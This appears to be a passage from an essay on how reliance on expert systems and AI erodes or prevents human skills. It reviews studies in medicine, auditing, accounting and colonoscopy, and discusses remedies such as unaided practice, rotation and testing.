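*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire it in the first place. A physician who has stopped reading X-rays without help may regain the skill with some practice, but a student who has always had a program to read them never had the skill and may not realize that anything is missing.

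### Programs that tried to teach

A program can give its users practice instead of taking it away. GUIDON, Clancey's tutoring program, had students work through cases that MYCIN had already solved. The student played the doctor, asked for facts about the patient and proposed causes. GUIDON compared each question and hypothesis with what MYCIN's rules would have concluded from the same facts, and kept an estimate of which rules the student knew. It used about 200 separate rules for teaching, including rules for when to interrupt. Because these rules contained no medical knowledge, Clancey could also use them with knowledge bases on other subjects.

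MYCIN's rules were poor teaching material. Under one rule, two particular bacteria were more likely if a patient had bacterial meningitis, was over 17 and was an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a student might conclude that age affected which bacteria were responsible. The order of the conditions also followed a plan that no rule made explicit, which was to establish meningitis first, then a bacterial cause, then the organism.

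Doctors also don't work through a case as MYCIN did. They usually think of a few possible diseases after hearing the first complaints, then ask questions to choose between them. Clancey and his colleagues therefore built a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored the diagnostic plan separately from the medical facts so that a tutor could teach the plan.

Woods reports that commercial developers sometimes dismissed good explanations because a user who learned from them to diagnose faults well might leave and compete with the company.

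The best early evidence that working with a program can improve doctors' own diagnoses comes from Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal built a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. It used statistics from past patients instead of experts' rules. The doctor examined the patient and filled in a standard form with details such as where the pain had started, and the program gave a probability for each common cause. In 1974 de Dombal and his colleagues reported that the doctors' own diagnoses had improved during a trial of the program. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 percent. After the trial, the figures moved back towards their earlier levels.

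Adams and colleagues published a much larger study in 1986, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients at eight centres. The accuracy of the initial diagnosis rose from 45.6 percent before the program to 65.3 percent afterwards, and the share of burst appendixes fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent. Much of the improvement may have come from the form, which made doctors ask every patient the same questions. The doctors also received regular feedback on their diagnoses, which many emergency doctors never get because the patient moves to another ward.

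Both studies compared results before and after the program arrived, so the doctors may have improved partly because they knew somebody was counting their mistakes. The headline figures also don't separate the effects of the form, the feedback and the computer. The relapse in Leeds suggests that the trial caused the improvement, but that it depended on the trial continuing. The relapse could also have happened because the doctors who had learned the most moved to other jobs, as junior hospital doctors in Britain regularly do.

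Liu and colleagues cite a recent trial in which medical students who used an AI learning platform scored 84.5 on average, compared with 81.7 for other students. The first group also spent 41.5 percent more time studying each day, which could easily account for the difference.

### What novices learn when the program does the task

Two audit experiments from around 1990 seem to give conflicting results on whether novices learn from an expert system that does the work for them. Murphy (1990) found that accounting students who worked through problems without an expert system gained more knowledge of the subject than students who used one. Eining and Dorr (1991) had students evaluate a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud. Students who practised with an expert system learned to make better judgements than those who practised with a questionnaire or no aid.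 Explanations made no clear difference in either experiment.

Murphy tested what students knew about the subject, whereas Eining and Dorr tested how well they judged cases. A student who practises alone may repeat the same mistake twenty times, while one who uses an expert system sees a good answer each time and can pick up the pattern. But she may not learn the reasons behind the pattern, which an auditor needs to notice that a rule doesn't fit an unusual company. Both experiments were short, and neither followed the students into their jobs.

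Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* reports a recent experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic assigned 52 software engineers a coding task and gave half of them an AI assistant. Both groups finished the task, but on a later quiz about what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group had particular trouble with questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The quiz covered a single task, so it doesn't show what happens to engineers who use AI for years.

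### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, who later worked on the experiment with insolvency professionals, proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain when a decision aid comes to control its user's judgement. According to the theory, people's reliance on an aid depends on their experience with the task, the task's difficulty, their familiarity with the aid, and how well the aid's way of working fits their own.

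The theory predicts that people with little experience will rely on the aid most. Experienced people will rely on it when the task is hard, they know the aid well and its reasoning is similar to their own. If the aid contains far more expertise than the user has, reliance is dangerous because the user can't tell when the aid is wrong. A trainee auditor using a sophisticated program is in this position, while a partner could treat the same program as a second opinion.

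Arnold and Sutton also predicted that, in the long term, continued use of expert systems will deskill users, and that if a whole profession uses them, its knowledge will stop growing. The second prediction follows from the first because expert systems such as XCON depend on experts for new rules. If a profession stops producing people who can supply those rules, its programs will keep applying old ones, and nobody will know enough to object.

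The evidence on the short-term predictions is mixed. The least experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment followed wrong advice most often, as the theory predicts. But the newest computer support staff in India rejected more of their tool's correct suggestions than mid-career staff did, although the theory predicts that they would rely on it most. The long-term predictions are harder to test because researchers must follow people at work for years or find a workplace that has lost its software.

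### Accountants without their software

Such a case arose by accident at a company whose accountants used a program to keep track of fixed assets, the things a business owns for years, such as vehicles and machinery. Accountants spread an asset's cost over its useful life, so a €40,000 van expected to last five years might add €8,000 to each year's expenses. The program did these calculations and produced the reports.

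The company dropped the program during a major reorganization. The accountants then couldn't do the task without it, which caused serious problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*. Qazinform reports that the accountants had by then relied on such software for more than a decade.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains the failure as a loop. As people rely more on a program, they and their managers become complacent. They then pay less attention to what the program is doing, whether its results are right and whether their own knowledge is up to date. Their skill declines, which leaves them more dependent on the program. In the van example, an accountant who has stopped checking results would not notice if the program charged €10,000 a year because somebody had entered a life of four years instead of five.

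Workers and their managers may not notice a loss of skill while the program is running, so anyone who relies on a human check needs more evidence than people's own word that they could still do the work. Surveys that measure worry can instead suggest a loss that hasn't happened. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites one in which 77 percent of American physicians worried about losing skills through reliance on AI, but some of them may be as good as ever.

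The evidence is limited to one company, which the researchers studied because something had gone wrong there. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues describe what is apparently the same company, and say that the program had seemed to work well. After ten years or more, some of the staff had probably joined too late ever to do the calculations by hand. Their difficulty would then be never-skilling, meaning that they had never learned the skill, and refresher training would not have prevented it. Nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived, so the study can't show how much skill any of them lost.

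### Polish doctors before and after AI

A study of colonoscopy does have measurements from before and after. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking partly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom she finds at least one. (This is not the share of a program's errors that she catches.)

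Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 so that doctors could get used to the system.

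Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, since the records lacked a reason for the examination in 37 percent of cases.

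The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women among the doctors, and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men. The men's drop could easily be due to chance. The two centres with the highest rates at the start fell the most, which Budzyń and colleagues accept could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

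The detection rate on days with AI is the hardest figure to explain by deskilling alone. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent they found before they had any AI. Either their skill had dropped so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something had lowered the rate for everyone, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients. After adjustment, the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the data don't settle the matter.

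Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these numbers that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomized trials might reflect a decline in the comparison group. If the AI made doctors worse on the days without it, comparing only the 25.3 percent with the 22.4 percent would overstate the AI's benefit, because part of the difference would come from that decline.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

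In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study, so the two papers do not come from competing research groups.

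| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors neither gained from the AI nor clearly lost anything afterwards. Three of them found more polyps at the end than at the start, and three found fewer. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but after adjustment they had kept none of the gain. Their unadjusted final detection rate of 36.3 percent was misleadingly high because their patients in that phase were older and so more likely to have polyps. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, so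 the trial is also evidence that this AI didn't teach the doctors much.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range for the final phase is about 23 to 31 percent, and the bottom of that range would be a fall of five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than five millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per patient didn't change, so the missed growths may have been mostly small ones, which the Norwegian measure would have left out.

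Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single centre for three years after half of its examination rooms received AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, but points out that developers of the AI were among the authors. The doctors also gained three years' experience during the study, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. The editorial wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but that study included none.

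Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was temporary. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had lost it altogether by the final phase. This fits the explanation given by Budzyń and colleagues, who think that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors who expected AI support detected fewer breast cancers. A doctor who searches less carefully because help is usually available still knows what an adenoma looks like, and may search carefully again once she knows that the help has gone.

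This would be good news for her patients if the hospital stopped using the AI. It is less reassuring while the hospital keeps using it, because she has to search as carefully as if she were alone to find the growths that the AI fails to mark. None of the three studies counted how many of the AI's misses the doctors caught.

### What it would cost to keep the skill

Some skills are not worth keeping. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* ("Does AI make doctors worse?"), Rosenbluth quotes Robert Wachter, who heads a department of medicine in San Francisco, asking whether the loss of skills matters. The stethoscope made older ways of examining the heart and lungs obsolete, and few people mind. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, replies that AI is different because people must supervise it for years, as the world changes and its answers get worse. In *Technology-induced erosion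 of skills*, Penttinen tests whether a skill is worth keeping by asking whether workers are still accountable for the task. If they are, they need to understand it well enough to respond when the program fails.

The simplest remedy is for doctors to work regularly without the program, but the patients they see on those days lose any benefit from it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If a hospital switched the AI off one day in five, 200 of every 1,000 patients would have an unaided examination, and in about 16 of them doctors would miss adenomas that they would have found with the AI. Detection would not fall on those days for doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who found no more with AI than without it.

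Two of the colonoscopy studies come close to testing this remedy, although none was designed to. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without it, far more than a hospital would normally schedule. If the fall in their detection rate was real deskilling, then working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. In the Japanese study, about half of the colonoscopies were also unaided, and performance did not decline.

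Doctors could also give their own answer in every case before they see the program's. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a scheme for supervising trainees that requires this. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the doctor still practises if she takes her own answer seriously, though each case takes somewhat longer. None of the studies described here tested the scheme's effect on long-term skill. This approach also suits diagnosis better than colonoscopy, where the AI marks growths while the doctor is still looking.

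Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through the overseer's job, mainly to protect their attention. Rotation could also protect skill if people spent the time away doing the work themselves. An employer would need more qualified staff and enough unautomated work to occupy them. The Norwegian trial resembled a slow rotation, with months with AI followed by months without it, and found no clear decline. But it had no group that used AI throughout, so it can't show that the break helped.

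Periodic testing could reveal a loss of skill that workers and managers hadn't noticed, though it would not preserve the skill. Detecting a loss from ordinary work is slow. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent in one doctor's adenoma detection rate, a hospital would need about 800 of her unaided colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and another 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known answers would be much quicker, and the test could include cases that the AI gets wrong, like the practice with failures that helped the Berlin students. A doctor will be more careful than usual during a test, though, so a good score would show that she can still find adenomas, but not that she looks for them as carefully in routine work.

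Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. They have begun doing this without waiting for trials.

The hardest choice is when trainees should start using AI. Liu and colleagues want students to learn to reason through cases before relying on it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees and early-career doctors first, because they benefit most from it. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 76 more patients per 1,000 with the AI than before they had it. A hospital that withheld the AI until doctors were fully trained would be accepting missed polyps in some patients so that those doctors became better at checking it.
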